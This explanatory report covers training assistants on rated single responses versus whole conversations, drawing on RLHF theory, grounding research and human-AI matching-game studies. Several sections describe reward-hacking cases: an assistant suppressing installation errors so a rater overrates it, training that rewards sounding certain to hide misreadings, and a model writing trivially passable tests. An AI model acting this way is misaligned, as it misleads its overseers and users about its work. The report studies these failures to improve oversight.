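# Training AI Assistants on Single Responses or on the Understanding a Whole Conversation Builds

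## How assistants are trained on rated responses, and what shared understanding means

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, programs that write text by predicting it piece by piece, which companies train further to give people useful answers. Part of this training uses judgments of single responses, in which a person or another model reads two candidate responses and picks the better one. People then use the finished assistant in conversations, where one response leads to the next question and the purpose may be a decision the user makes a week later. Researchers disagree about whether training on single responses neglects the purpose of the whole conversation, and about what developers should reward instead.

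A tenant asks an assistant how much notice she must give before moving out. The assistant answers that a month's written notice usually ends a month-to-month tenancy, and that local rules vary. She pays rent every month, so she assumes this applies to her. She asks for a letter, and the assistant writes a courteous one. She then asks how to get her deposit back, and the assistant suggests photographing the rooms, asking for an inspection and leaving a forwarding address. None of the three responses contains an error, and a rater would score them all well. But she signed a twelve-month lease five months ago, and she ends the conversation believing that she will owe nothing after next month. The assistant would probably have learned about the lease if it had asked in its first response whether she was renting for a fixed term.

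### From pairs of responses to a trained model

The standard recipe for training assistants goes back to InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI described in 2022. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. First, developers take a model that only continues text and train it on example questions with good answers, about 10,000 in InstructGPT's case, until it learns to answer. Second, they take a context $x$, meaning the user's latest message and whatever came before it, have the model write two responses, and record which one a judge prefers. They use many such records to fit a reward model, a second model that scores any response. Third, they train the assistant to write responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

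The link between scores and choices is a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If $y_c$ is the response the judge chose, $y_r$ the one the judge rejected, and $r$ the score, then

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and a response that scores two points higher than the other has about an 88% chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over the data.

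The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to the score of every response to one context leaves the predicted choices unchanged. A reward model can therefore learn from these comparisons which response best suits the tenant's question about her deposit, but not whether her conversation had already gone wrong.

For the last step, write $\pi$ for the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for a frozen copy of it from before this step. The aim is

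$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The second term measures how far the model's response probabilities have drifted from those of the frozen copy, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that drift is penalized. Developers need this term because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a model trained too hard to maximize the reward model's scores ends up exploiting its mistakes. The classic algorithm for optimizing this objective is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) also gives as the last stage of the pipeline. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes the better-than-expected ones more likely, limiting how much the model changes at each step.

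Direct preference optimization (DPO), which dates from 2023, does without the separate reward model. The aim above has an exact solution, $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $Z(x)$ just makes the probabilities add up to one. Read backwards, this solution gives the score of any response: take the logarithm of how many times likelier the trained model makes the response than the frozen copy does, multiply by $\beta$, and add a term, $\beta \log Z(x)$, that depends only on the context. Put this into the Bradley-Terry formula and the $Z(x)$ terms cancel, since both responses answer the same context. What remains is a loss that developers can apply to the assistant directly:

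$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

In the comparisons that Lambert reviews, DPO performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning, but many developers use it because it is much simpler. The two hardly differ for the purposes of this report, since both are per-response preference training, in which a model learns from judgments of which of several responses to the same conversation so far is better.

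A judge may read twenty earlier turns before choosing a response, but the judgment still covers one response. According to Lambert, raters usually compare responses to the final message only. When they judge responses at every turn, the conversation continues from the chosen one, and developers can later split it into one training example per turn. Each example ends at the response and excludes what the user wrote next. In reinforcement learning, this is a bandit problem, in which a choice is rewarded immediately and does not affect later choices. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between static tests, where the history is fixed in advance, and interactive tests, where the next message depends on what the model has just written.

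The rater is often not the user. Lambert lists as an open question whether the same person should write the prompt and rate the responses, because people may reward flattery when they rate answers to their own questions. Separating the roles also has a drawback, since an outside rater has never seen the tenant's lease.

Preference training is also no longer the whole training recipe. Tülu 3, an open recipe that the Allen Institute for AI published in 2024, trains a model on about a million example answers, then on about a million preference pairs, and then by reinforcement learning on some 10,000 problems whose answers a program can check. Reinforcement learning has since taken a growing share of the computing. In the best-known open preference datasets, a model rather than a person judges the responses. The leading companies do not publish their full recipes. Evidence about per-response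 preference training therefore applies to one part of a commercial assistant's training, though that part most shapes the assistant's manner in conversation.

### Common ground and grounding

The tenant took it as settled that her tenancy ran from month to month, but the assistant had only named a condition. Philosophers and psychologists call what was missing common ground. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines it as whatever the members of a group think they jointly know, believe, perceive or assume. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* compares it to a container of information, made of glass because everyone in the conversation must have equal access to the contents.

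Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, starts from a stricter notion, common belief. A proposition is common belief in a group if everyone believes it, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end. People need these extra layers to coordinate. If Ken and Maggy separately plan to be at the British Museum at noon, neither can count on the other being there. They need an agreement, and each must know that the other has understood it. Stalnaker then loosens the definition, because people often go along with things they do not believe. For example, if Alice asks Bob, who is holding his baby daughter, "how old is he?", Bob may give the age without correcting her, and both then talk as if the baby were a boy for the rest of the conversation.

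The looser version suits assistants because it requires only that each party act as though the point were settled, which a program can do whether or not it believes anything. Common ground can also be false, even when one party knows it is.

Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, argue that a statement enters the common ground only when speaker and listener both believe that the listener has understood it "well enough for current purposes", a standard that is lower for gossip than for a legal notice. Many theories of conversation had assumed that a statement enters as soon as someone utters it, or at least unless someone objects. Suppose Ann tells Bob "She's leaving", meaning that Connie is leaving her job. Bob may hear "She's sleeping", or think of Diane, or think that Connie is leaving her husband. If nobody checks, Ann and Bob will have different ideas of what they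 share, and every later remark will build on that difference. A contribution therefore has two phases. One person presents an utterance, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. Clark and Schaefer insist that in this process, called grounding, people look for positive signs of understanding as well as fixing errors as they surface.

The utterances that do the work are grounding acts:

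- **Clarifying question.** In a recorded conversation that Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, analyse, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She comes back with "have a car?", he says "yeah", and only then does she answer no.
- **Acknowledgment.** This is the "uh huh", "yeah" or "m" with which a listener lets the speaker carry on.
- **Follow-up question.** Ken introduces Desmond to Julia as someone who, like her, loves to ski, and Julia asks Desmond where he skis. Her question builds on what Ken has just told her.
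- **Repair.** In a comic exchange that Clark and Brennan quote, Miss Dimple asks Chico where she can get a hold of him. He replies that he is very ticklish, and she tries again: "I mean, where do you live?"

Some responses are stronger evidence of understanding than others. Mohapatra, Hassan and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational Grounding*, labelled the grounding acts in 480 dialogues between people and graded how firmly each piece of information had been grounded. The grade was high if the listener repeated the information back, medium if they said "okay", and low if they just moved on to something else. The tenant's move from the letter to her deposit would get a low grade, yet to an assistant it looks as if she is satisfied and has another question.

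*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) calls what the assistant did in return "presumptive grounding", which means assuming that one has understood and going straight to suggestions. Researchers have measured how often assistants do this compared with people. Users may not make up for it. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, reports that people talking to each other start a repair about once every 1.4 minutes, but do so less often when they know the other party is artificial.

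### Three targets

"Understanding" in a conversation with an assistant can mean that the assistant understands the user's goal, that the user and the assistant take the same things as settled, or that the user ends up with true beliefs. Any one of these can hold while the other two fail.

In the original exchange, the assistant understood that the tenant wanted to move out and stop paying, and it worked towards that goal. Nothing else went right. They did not share an assumption about her lease, and she left with a false belief.

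Suppose she says at the start that she rents month to month, the assistant repeats this back, and she confirms it. The point is now common ground by any definition, and firmly grounded, but it is false. Suppose also that she doesn't want to leave and only hopes a notice letter will scare her landlord into fixing the boiler, while the assistant helps her prepare to move out. Then the conversation has achieved only a shared false assumption about her lease.

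Or suppose the assistant mistakes her for a landlord. It explains that a tenant on a fixed term generally owes rent until the term ends, unless the lease or the landlord allows an earlier exit. She recognizes her own lease in the description and learns the truth, even though the assistant is wrong about what she wants and whose problem they are discussing.

These cases are contrived, but they affect how one should read experiments. The number of clarifying questions an assistant asks is some evidence of how hard it works to establish common ground, but little evidence of whether the user ends up right. A quiz after the conversation helps measure whether the user is right, but reveals little about the assistant's effort. A training method could improve either result without changing the other.

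### Three answers

One answer to the tenant's problem is that developers only need better ratings of single responses. A rater can see that her first message leaves out the kind of lease, and can prefer a response that asks. If raters instead reward answers that look confident and complete, the remedy on this view is better instructions, better-informed raters and more examples of conversations that go wrong. The training methods described above can teach an assistant to ask clarifying questions as readily as to use bullet points. Lambert judges that the choice among DPO's many variants matters far less than the starting model and the data, and this answer applies the same reasoning to the choice of what to reward. But it requires a difficult judgment from raters, who have to predict where a conversation will go without seeing the rest of it.

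Those who want to reward the whole conversation doubt that anyone can do this reliably. As Li and colleagues put the case, the quality of a turn depends on its local helpfulness and also on how it shapes the turns that follow. They write the aim as

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t\right],$$

where $u_t$ is whatever value turn $t$ yields and the expectation runs over conversations that the model itself helps to steer. A clarifying question yields little when the assistant asks it. Its value comes a turn or two later, and multi-turn reinforcement learning credits the question with what it brought about. CollabLLM, for instance, scores a response by playing the conversation forward with a simulated user.

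But the tenant was happy with her whole conversation, and would have given it full marks if she had scored it as she closed the window. The third answer is therefore that the reward has to come from the user's later outcome or from what the user believes. A rater could judge the advice after seeing its results (hindsight feedback), or developers could compute a reward from how accurate the user's beliefs are after the conversation (a belief-based reward).

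Formally, this fits in Li and colleagues' sum, since $u_t$ can stand for downstream task success as well as user satisfaction. It also does not require scoring whole conversations, because raters can judge a single piece of advice in hindsight. The second answer is mainly about how much of a conversation the score should cover, and the third is about what the score should measure. The third requires information that ordinary chats do not supply. Somebody has to wait until the landlord's demand for the remaining six months' rent arrives, or know what the lease says and find out what the tenant thinks it says.

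## Theory: when the best response at each turn is also best for the conversation

Engineers who built telephone booking systems in the 2000s described the tenant's problem mathematically. A caller wants something the system cannot observe, and after each utterance the system has to choose between asking another question and acting on its best guess. The engineers modelled this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a multi-step decision problem in which the decision-maker never sees the true state and works from probabilities instead. Developers can use the same mathematics to determine when they can safely rate an assistant's responses one at a time.

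### Planning for a goal the system cannot see

As Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013) explain in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, a system of this kind keeps a probability for every goal the user might have. If the goal stays fixed, the system updates these probabilities after each exchange by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{t+1}(g) \propto P(o_{t+1} \mid g, a_t)\, b_t(g).$$

Here $b_t(g)$ is the probability of goal $g$ beforehand, $a_t$ is what the system said, and $o_{t+1}$ is what it heard in reply.

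Williams (2010), in *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world*, describes a toy example. A caller wants to travel between two of three cities, which makes six possible goals. Printing the right ticket earns 10 points, printing the wrong one loses 10, and asking a question loses 1. If the system's best guess has probability $p$ of being right, printing at once earns $10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$ points on average. Asking a question that revealed the goal, then printing the right ticket, would earn $10 - 1 = 9$, so the system should ask unless it is more than 95% sure. Williams's simulated speech recognizer made mistakes, so one question did not always reveal the goal. A planner that kept probabilities for all the goals scored better than one that tracked a single best guess, and its lead grew as the recognizer got worse.

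Paek and Horvitz (2000), in *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty*, applied this reasoning to grounding. They observed that people seem to weigh the trouble of asking for clarification now against the trouble of untangling a misunderstanding later. Their Bayesian Receptionist, a prototype for the front desks at Microsoft, estimated the probability that it had understood the visitor and took the action with the highest expected utility, such as providing the service, saying "uh huh", or checking with "You want a shuttle, right?" To decide what to find out next, it could calculate how much knowing the answer to a question would improve its decision on average. It looked only one question ahead, because working through every possible sequence of questions takes too long.

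Designers had to list the possible goals for these systems and set the points by hand. Even a moderately sized system could have more than $10^{10}$ states, so engineers had to approximate. An assistant built on a language model has no such list and learns its reward from people's judgments, but it faces the same choice. *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (2026) applies the older approach to today's models. Its program keeps probabilities over a set of candidates and uses its uncertainty to decide whether to gather information or commit.

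### When a rating of one response is enough

Let $h$ be the conversation so far, ending with the user's latest message, and let $y$ be a possible response at turn $t$. The Q-value of $y$ is the total value that the rest of the conversation can be expected to yield if the assistant gives this response and then carries on in its usual way, $\pi$:

$$Q^{\pi}(h,y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{T} u_k \,\middle|\, h,\, y,\, \text{then } \pi\right].$$

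The average runs over the goals the user might have, given $h$, and over everything that both sides might say next.

$Q^*$ is a response's Q-value when the assistant continues in the best possible way. An assistant that picks the response with the highest $Q^*$ at every turn gets the most value from the whole conversation. At the last turn, $Q^*$ is just the value of that turn, so the highest is best. One turn earlier, $Q^*$ already includes the value of the best possible last turn, so the highest is again best. The same reasoning applies to every earlier turn. If raters' scores equalled $Q^*$, developers could treat each response as a separate bandit problem without reducing the value of the whole conversation.

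A reward model cannot detect whether the tenant's conversation has already gone wrong, but that wouldn't matter either, because it only has to score the question "Is your lease for a fixed term?" above the tips about the deposit.

Nobody knows how the best possible assistant would continue, so a rater can at most estimate $Q^{\pi}$ for the current one. Picking the response with the highest $Q^{\pi}$ at each turn gives an assistant at least as good as the old one, but the new assistant continues differently, so raters have to redo their ratings. This matters especially for clarifying questions. Even a sensible question is worthless if the assistant ignores the answer, and a rater would be right to mark it down.

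Methods that train on whole conversations often estimate $Q^{\pi}$. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) points out that high scores on individual responses need not add up to a high score for the conversation. It estimates $Q^{\pi}$ by playing the conversation forward with a simulated user, and can then sort responses to the same message into chosen and rejected ones and run ordinary DPO. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) generates two responses to the same history, lets the assistant finish both conversations, and subtracts one final score from the other. On average, this gives the difference between the two Q-values. Both methods still train by comparing single responses, but the scores come from the conversations that follow them.

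### Asking or answering

Suppose a request has two equally likely readings. Success is worth 1, and each turn subtracts 0.1 for the user's time. If the assistant asks which reading the user means, it succeeds on the second turn, and the conversation is worth $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$.

If it answers at once, it guesses right half the time, for $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$. When it guesses wrong, the user notices with probability $q$, corrects it, and gets the right answer on the second turn, for 0.8. Otherwise the user leaves with the wrong answer, for $-0.1$. Altogether, answering at once is worth

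$$\tfrac12(0.9) + \tfrac12\big[0.8q - 0.1(1-q)\big] = 0.40 + 0.45q.$$

Asking is better when $q$ is below $0.40/0.45$, or about 0.89. If users always notice a misunderstanding, the assistant should answer at once, since asking yields 0.05 less. But answering at once loses half the value if they never notice. The choice therefore depends more on whether users notice misunderstandings than on how much they dislike questions. The tenant had no reason to suspect that the answer did not apply to her, so her $q$ was close to zero.

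The threshold depends on the assumptions, so always asking is no better justified than never asking. If one reading has an 80% chance of being right, asking is better only when $q$ is below about 0.56. At 90%, asking is never better, because the risk of a wrong guess is no larger than the penalty for an extra turn. If acting on a wrong answer does harm worth 1, as it might if the user were left unable to pay rent, the original threshold rises from 0.89 to about 0.95.

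### How ratings miss the long-run value

A rater who counts only what the response itself delivers would give the immediate answer 0.40 (0.50 for its even chance of being right, minus 0.10 for the turn it uses) and the question $-0.10$, and so would prefer the answer whatever $q$ is. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why assistants so often assume one reading of an ambiguous request. Annotators who see only the conversation so far cannot easily judge how much a question would help, and may prefer a complete but presumptuous answer. Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, make the same point.

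Zhang and colleagues address this by labelling a clarifying question after one more exchange. Simulated users who meant different things reply to the question, the model answers each of them, and the question's score is the share of users who get the answer they wanted. A direct answer's score is the share of users it suits. When the scores tie, the method prefers the direct answer, which is equivalent to a very small penalty per turn. However, the labels also treat a wrong direct answer as final, which sets $q$ to zero, the value most favourable to asking. Real users sometimes correct the assistant, so training on these labels could teach it to ask too often.

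Foresight is also of limited use when the rated conversations differ from the ones the assistant will have. Gao and colleagues warn of this problem, called covariate shift. If another model wrote the earlier turns in the training data, the assistant learns to respond in that model's conversations but later has to respond in its own. For instance, if the other model seldom asked questions, the assistant gets little practice at using users' answers.

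The rater may also not know the user's goal any better than the assistant does. Suppose two raters interpret the ambiguous request differently, and users never notice when the assistant misinterprets it. The rater who shares the assistant's interpretation values the answer at 0.9 and the question at 0.8, and chooses the answer. The other values them at $-0.1$ and 0.8, and chooses the question. Each response gets one vote, and the Bradley-Terry formula therefore gives the two responses equal scores, although asking is worth twice as much on average. The votes record which response each rater preferred, but not by how much. Letting users vote would not help, since they would split in the same way. The formula assumes that raters are less consistent when the difference in value is small, which would reveal something about its size, but a developer cannot count on this. Averaging scores across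 users, as Zhang and colleagues do, keeps the information about how much better one response is.

The hardest case is a rater whose beliefs the response has itself shaped. Let the user give the score at the end of the conversation. A user who has not noticed the wrong reading thinks that the assistant succeeded in one turn, and awards 0.9. So the average score for answering at once is

$$\tfrac12(0.9) + \tfrac12\big[0.8q + 0.9(1-q)\big] = 0.90 - 0.05q.$$

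| Chance $q$ that the user notices a wrong reading | Asking first | Answering at once: real value | Answering at once: user's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Answering at once always gets a higher score from the user than asking. The score also rises as $q$ falls, so if the assistant can make its mistakes harder to notice, for example by sounding more certain, training will push it to do so. A reward that covers more turns does not help, because this user has seen the entire conversation. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) calls this kind of score a foresight value, because it depends on what the rater expects to happen after the conversation, and proposes hindsight feedback instead.

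### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove a general result about raters with incomplete information. In their model a rater compares two complete sequences of events, but sees only some observations $O(s)$ of each sequence $s$, such as a log file. From these the rater forms a belief $B$ about what really happened, and tends to choose the sequence that is worth more on average under that belief. Developers who then run RLHF as usual, as if the rater had seen everything, end up training the assistant to maximize

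$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot \mid O(s))}\big[G(s')\big]$$

in place of the real value $G(s)$. The assistant learns to produce sequences that look good to the rater.

Lang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that installs graphics software on a user's computer. The assistant can add code to the command to suppress error messages. When the log contains no message about the installation, the rater cannot tell whether the assistant never tried, or tried, failed and hid the errors. If the rater thinks hiding is unlikely enough, RLHF teaches the assistant to hide them. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the rater overestimates the assistant's behaviour by more than they would the best behaviour, and that it also looks more valuable to them than the best behaviour would.

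The opposite fault, overjustification, occurs when the assistant gives up real value to correct a rater's underestimate of its work. In a second example, a successful installation normally leaves no trace in the log, so a sceptical rater suspects that nothing happened. The assistant learns to switch on a long, detailed log that the rater would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan next week's.

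Their theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. If RLHF favours a behaviour that is not truly the best, and does not also favour the best one, then the favoured behaviour must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The result also applies to DPO, because DPO learns from the same judgments.

The ask-or-answer example fits the theorem. When $q$ is below 0.89, asking is the better choice, but the user scores an immediate answer higher. The user overrates the immediate answer by $0.5(1-q)$ on average and does not overrate the question. This meets the definition of deceptive inflation, even though the assistant need not know that it has misread the request.

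Lang and colleagues also ask what developers could do if they knew exactly what the rater believed. Sometimes this knowledge is enough to work out what the assistant's behaviour is really worth. In the long-log example, the rater's choices and beliefs together determine the real value of every sequence, up to a constant. They do not in the hidden-errors example, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant had suppressed errors, so no comparison can distinguish the two. In a small experiment with four settings, ordinary RLHF missed the best behaviour every time, while a version that took the rater's beliefs into account found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck.

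Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, extend this idea. They recall a simulated robot hand that people were training to grasp a ball. The raters watched on video and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If developers knew that the raters believed the hand had grasped the ball, they could count the approval as approval of grasping rather than of hovering. In the tenant's case, developers would need to know that she approved of advice for a month-to-month tenancy and that she wrongly believed she had one.

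Lang and colleagues assume in their model that what the rater observes depends on the state of the world and not directly on what the assistant says or does. This is a serious limitation for chat. The tenant, for example, had to judge whether the assistant's answer applied to her mainly from the answer itself. The theorem probably understates the problem for conversations, because an assistant that writes the evidence can make itself look good more easily than one that can only clean up a log.

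### Rewarding each turn for a more accurate belief

Suppose that developers could find out after every turn what the tenant believes. Let $p_t$ be the probability that she gives to the truth, namely that she will owe rent after next month, and score her belief as $S_t = 1 - (1-p_t)^2$, one of the rules that statisticians use to grade forecasts. Now reward each turn by the change in this score. Over the conversation the rewards add up to

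$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(S_t - S_{t-1}\big) = S_T - S_0,$$

because every score in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus.

If she starts at even odds, $S_0$ is 0.75. An answer that leaves her 80% sure, wrongly, that she will owe nothing lowers the score to 0.36, for a reward of $-0.39$. If the assistant then asks about the lease and explains what a fixed term means, and she becomes 90% sure of the truth, the score rises to 0.99, for a reward of 0.63. The total reward is 0.24, the same as $0.99 - 0.75$. The assistant therefore gets no extra reward for misleading her and then correcting her, or for splitting one explanation into five.

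Since $S_0$ was fixed before the assistant wrote anything, an assistant trained to maximize this total has the same aim as one that gets a single score for her final belief. Lang and colleagues mention the wider principle, called potential shaping, that rewards of this form change the total only by a constant and so never change which behaviour is best. If the reward measures satisfaction instead of accuracy, the per-turn changes add up to her final satisfaction, which was high even though the conversation misled her. Both rewards arrive after every turn, but only the satisfaction reward is high for that conversation, so what a reward measures matters more than how often the assistant receives it.

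The best response at each turn is also best for the conversation only if training credits a response with later rewards as well as its own. Training that scored each turn alone would favour a plausible guess over a clarifying question, even with a perfect measure of accuracy.

### The case for rating single responses

Per-response ratings have practical advantages that the formulas above leave out. Suppose one response leads to a successful conversation 50% of the time and another 55%. Detecting that difference from the results takes about 1,600 conversations with each response by the usual statistical standards, because so much else affects how a conversation ends. If raters can recognize the better response three times out of four, about 30 comparisons are enough. Each comparison also takes less time, since nobody has to finish the conversation.

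Scores for single responses also make it obvious which response deserves the credit. When a ten-turn conversation gets one score, the training algorithm has to determine which of the ten responses helped. Gao and colleagues solve this by branching two conversations from a shared history, but each label then requires completing both. The alternative is to train a second large model to predict the value of each turn, which takes more memory and can make training unstable. Young and colleagues report that one method used in earlier systems needed around 100,000 simulated dialogues, even with only five features of the conversation and ten kinds of action to choose from.

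More data does not correct a systematic error, however. If users score a misreading at 0.9, training will reward it whether there are a thousand users or a million, and the additional users will only make the estimate of that score more precise. The choice is therefore between a noisy measure of the right quantity and a precise measure of a related one, and which is better depends on how much the two quantities differ.

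*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defends single-step training on grounds of safety. When a reward is imperfect, a system that plans over many steps can find strategies that score well but that no overseer understands. In one experiment, a model first wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were trivially easy to pass. The paper's alternative trains the model to maximize only the reward for the current step, $r^I + r^A$, where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's forecast of how much the step will help later. The forecast serves as a Q-value, but it must come from the overseer's judgment rather than from observing what follows. A high score at a later step therefore adds nothing to the reward for an earlier one, and in the experiment the model stopped writing trivial tests.

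For a chat assistant, this method would remove the incentive to spend the early turns preparing the user to be pleased at the end. It would also rule out labels based on playing conversations forward to see how they turn out, and ratings collected after the user has acted on the advice. It does not stop a single response from flattering the user or hiding a misreading, and Farquhar and colleagues name sycophancy as a problem their method cannot solve. They did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited, because a model trained this way also misses good strategies that its overseer fails to foresee.

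## Studies of how people and assistants reach shared understanding

In the calculations above, the choice between asking and answering depends mostly on how often people notice a misunderstanding. Researchers can rarely tell this from ordinary conversations, because nobody records what each person had in mind. Psychologists therefore use a matching game, in which the experimenter knows what the speaker meant and can check what the listener understood. Researchers have since played such games with language models, and others have counted grounding acts in logs of real chats.

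### Matching games between people

In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) seated two students on either side of an opaque screen, each with the same 12 cards. The cards showed tangram figures, abstract shapes with no agreed names. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order and had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange their own cards the same way. The pair repeated the task several times with the same figures in new orders.

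Descriptions become much shorter as the game goes on. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, followed one pair who needed 54 words and six remarks to settle a figure on the first trial. They needed only 11 words by the third trial and four by the sixth. Many other studies have found the same pattern. Once two people have agreed what to call a figure, the name is common ground and the director can use it instead of a description.

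Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain such behaviour by a principle of least collaborative effort: people try to minimize the work they do together rather than the work each does alone. Offering a rough description and letting the listener help is often less work for the pair than composing a description that nobody could mistake. In one of their examples, a speaker says "the small blue cap we talked about before?" and waits for a "yeah" before going on. In another, a speaker gets as far as "that tree has, uh, uh", and the listener supplies "tentworms". A rater who saw only the unfinished sentence would mark it down, although the listener supplied the right word almost at once.

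The principle does not imply that asking questions is better in itself. People usually accept a description by carrying on with the conversation, which takes no extra effort but, as in the tenant's case, is weak evidence that they understood.

Schober and Clark (1989), in *Understanding by Addressees and Overhearers*, added a third person who listened to the game without taking part. Overhearers heard every word and arranged the same figures, but less accurately than the matcher did. The matcher could say when a description was not enough, and the director moved on once the matcher understood, whether or not the overhearer did.

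A rater who reads a transcript is in a similar position and may therefore misjudge what the user and the assistant understood. This is an inference, because Schober and Clark's overhearers arranged figures and did not rate answers. A rater can also reread the conversation and may know the subject better than the user does. The comparison fits best when the user's meaning depends on something the user never wrote down, such as the tenant's lease.

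### The same kind of game with models

*Talk Less, Interact Better* (Hua and Artzi, 2024) tests whether models shorten their language as people do when they refer to the same thing again. In the paper's example, a patient who asks a nurse for "the medicine for my back pain in a small blue medicine bottle" is likely to ask a week later for "my back meds". Five models, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Opus, described four similar images over six rounds, with GPT-4 as the listener.

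None of the models became more efficient without special instructions. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer descriptions as the game went on, and the two open models mostly repeated themselves. When Hua and Artzi told the models to shorten their messages, the three stronger ones did so but kept changing the words, so the listener had to work out a new name each time. They behaved roughly as people do only when they were also told to reuse earlier words. GPT-4 did better as a listener, and its accuracy rose over the rounds much as people's does.

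Hua and Artzi conclude that the training of the time did not produce this habit. But they tested only finished models, so it is unclear from their results which stage of training was responsible.

In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) paired 40 people with GPT-4.1 to solve puzzles. In each pair, a helper saw a target pattern of four pieces and typed instructions to a worker, who had to rebuild the pattern by choosing from 24 similar-looking pieces. Half the participants played the helper and half the worker, with the model in the other role. In half of the pairs, the helper could also see a picture of the worker's board. After a practice puzzle, each pair solved four more that used the same pieces in different patterns, so agreeing on names for the pieces would have saved effort.

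Pairs rebuilt the pattern correctly more often when the helper could see the board. In earlier studies, pairs of people who lost a shared view made up for it by talking and checking more. The pairs with GPT-4.1 wrote about as much without a shared view as with one, and when a person was the helper, the model asked fewer clarifying questions and the person made fewer repairs without the shared view. The pairs' success did not improve over the four puzzles in either condition.

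Some possible reasons appear in the chat logs. When one participant asked "is that right?", the model replied that it could not see the board and gave the next instruction. Another participant told the model to rotate a piece by 90 degrees, and had to repeat this in the next puzzle. The model kept writing "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" long after "the checkerboard" would have been enough. When the two sides settled on a convention, the people did most of the adapting. For example, they began to use the software's identification numbers for the pieces after the model mentioned them.

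Each combination of role and view had only ten people, and all of them worked with the same model. Poelitz and colleagues also did not test pairs of people in the same chat window, so their comparison with people relies on older studies of spoken conversation, where asking an extra question takes less effort than typing one. They cite two other 2026 studies in which people and AI systems did settle on shared names for things.

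### Whether people notice a wrong guess

In a second study, *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) replayed instructions from these games to three models. GPT-4.1 asked a clarifying question after 3.5% of the instructions, GPT-5 after 16.7% and GPT-5.5 after 6.2%. GPT-4.1 rarely asked even though it had chosen the right piece only 53% of the time. GPT-5's questions were at least partly well aimed, since it asked them after 22% of the instructions that the original worker had got wrong and 11% of those the worker had got right.

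The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were only partly useful. When the researchers asked for a probability for each piece, vaguer instructions produced more even probabilities, as they should. But putting look-alike pieces on the board raised the error rate from 19% to 50% and barely changed how even the probabilities were. On roughly four turns in ten, adding the look-alikes changed which piece got the highest probability. The new top choice was a look-alike more often than not, and the models were almost as confident in it as in their earlier choice.

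The researchers then asked 210 people to read recorded games up to one of GPT-4.1's messages, imagine themselves as the helper, and decide whether to accept the move. Only 36% of the moves were correct. Each person saw one of five versions:

| What the reader saw | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
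| The description, with doubt expressed on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The description, with doubt expressed where the model's own uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

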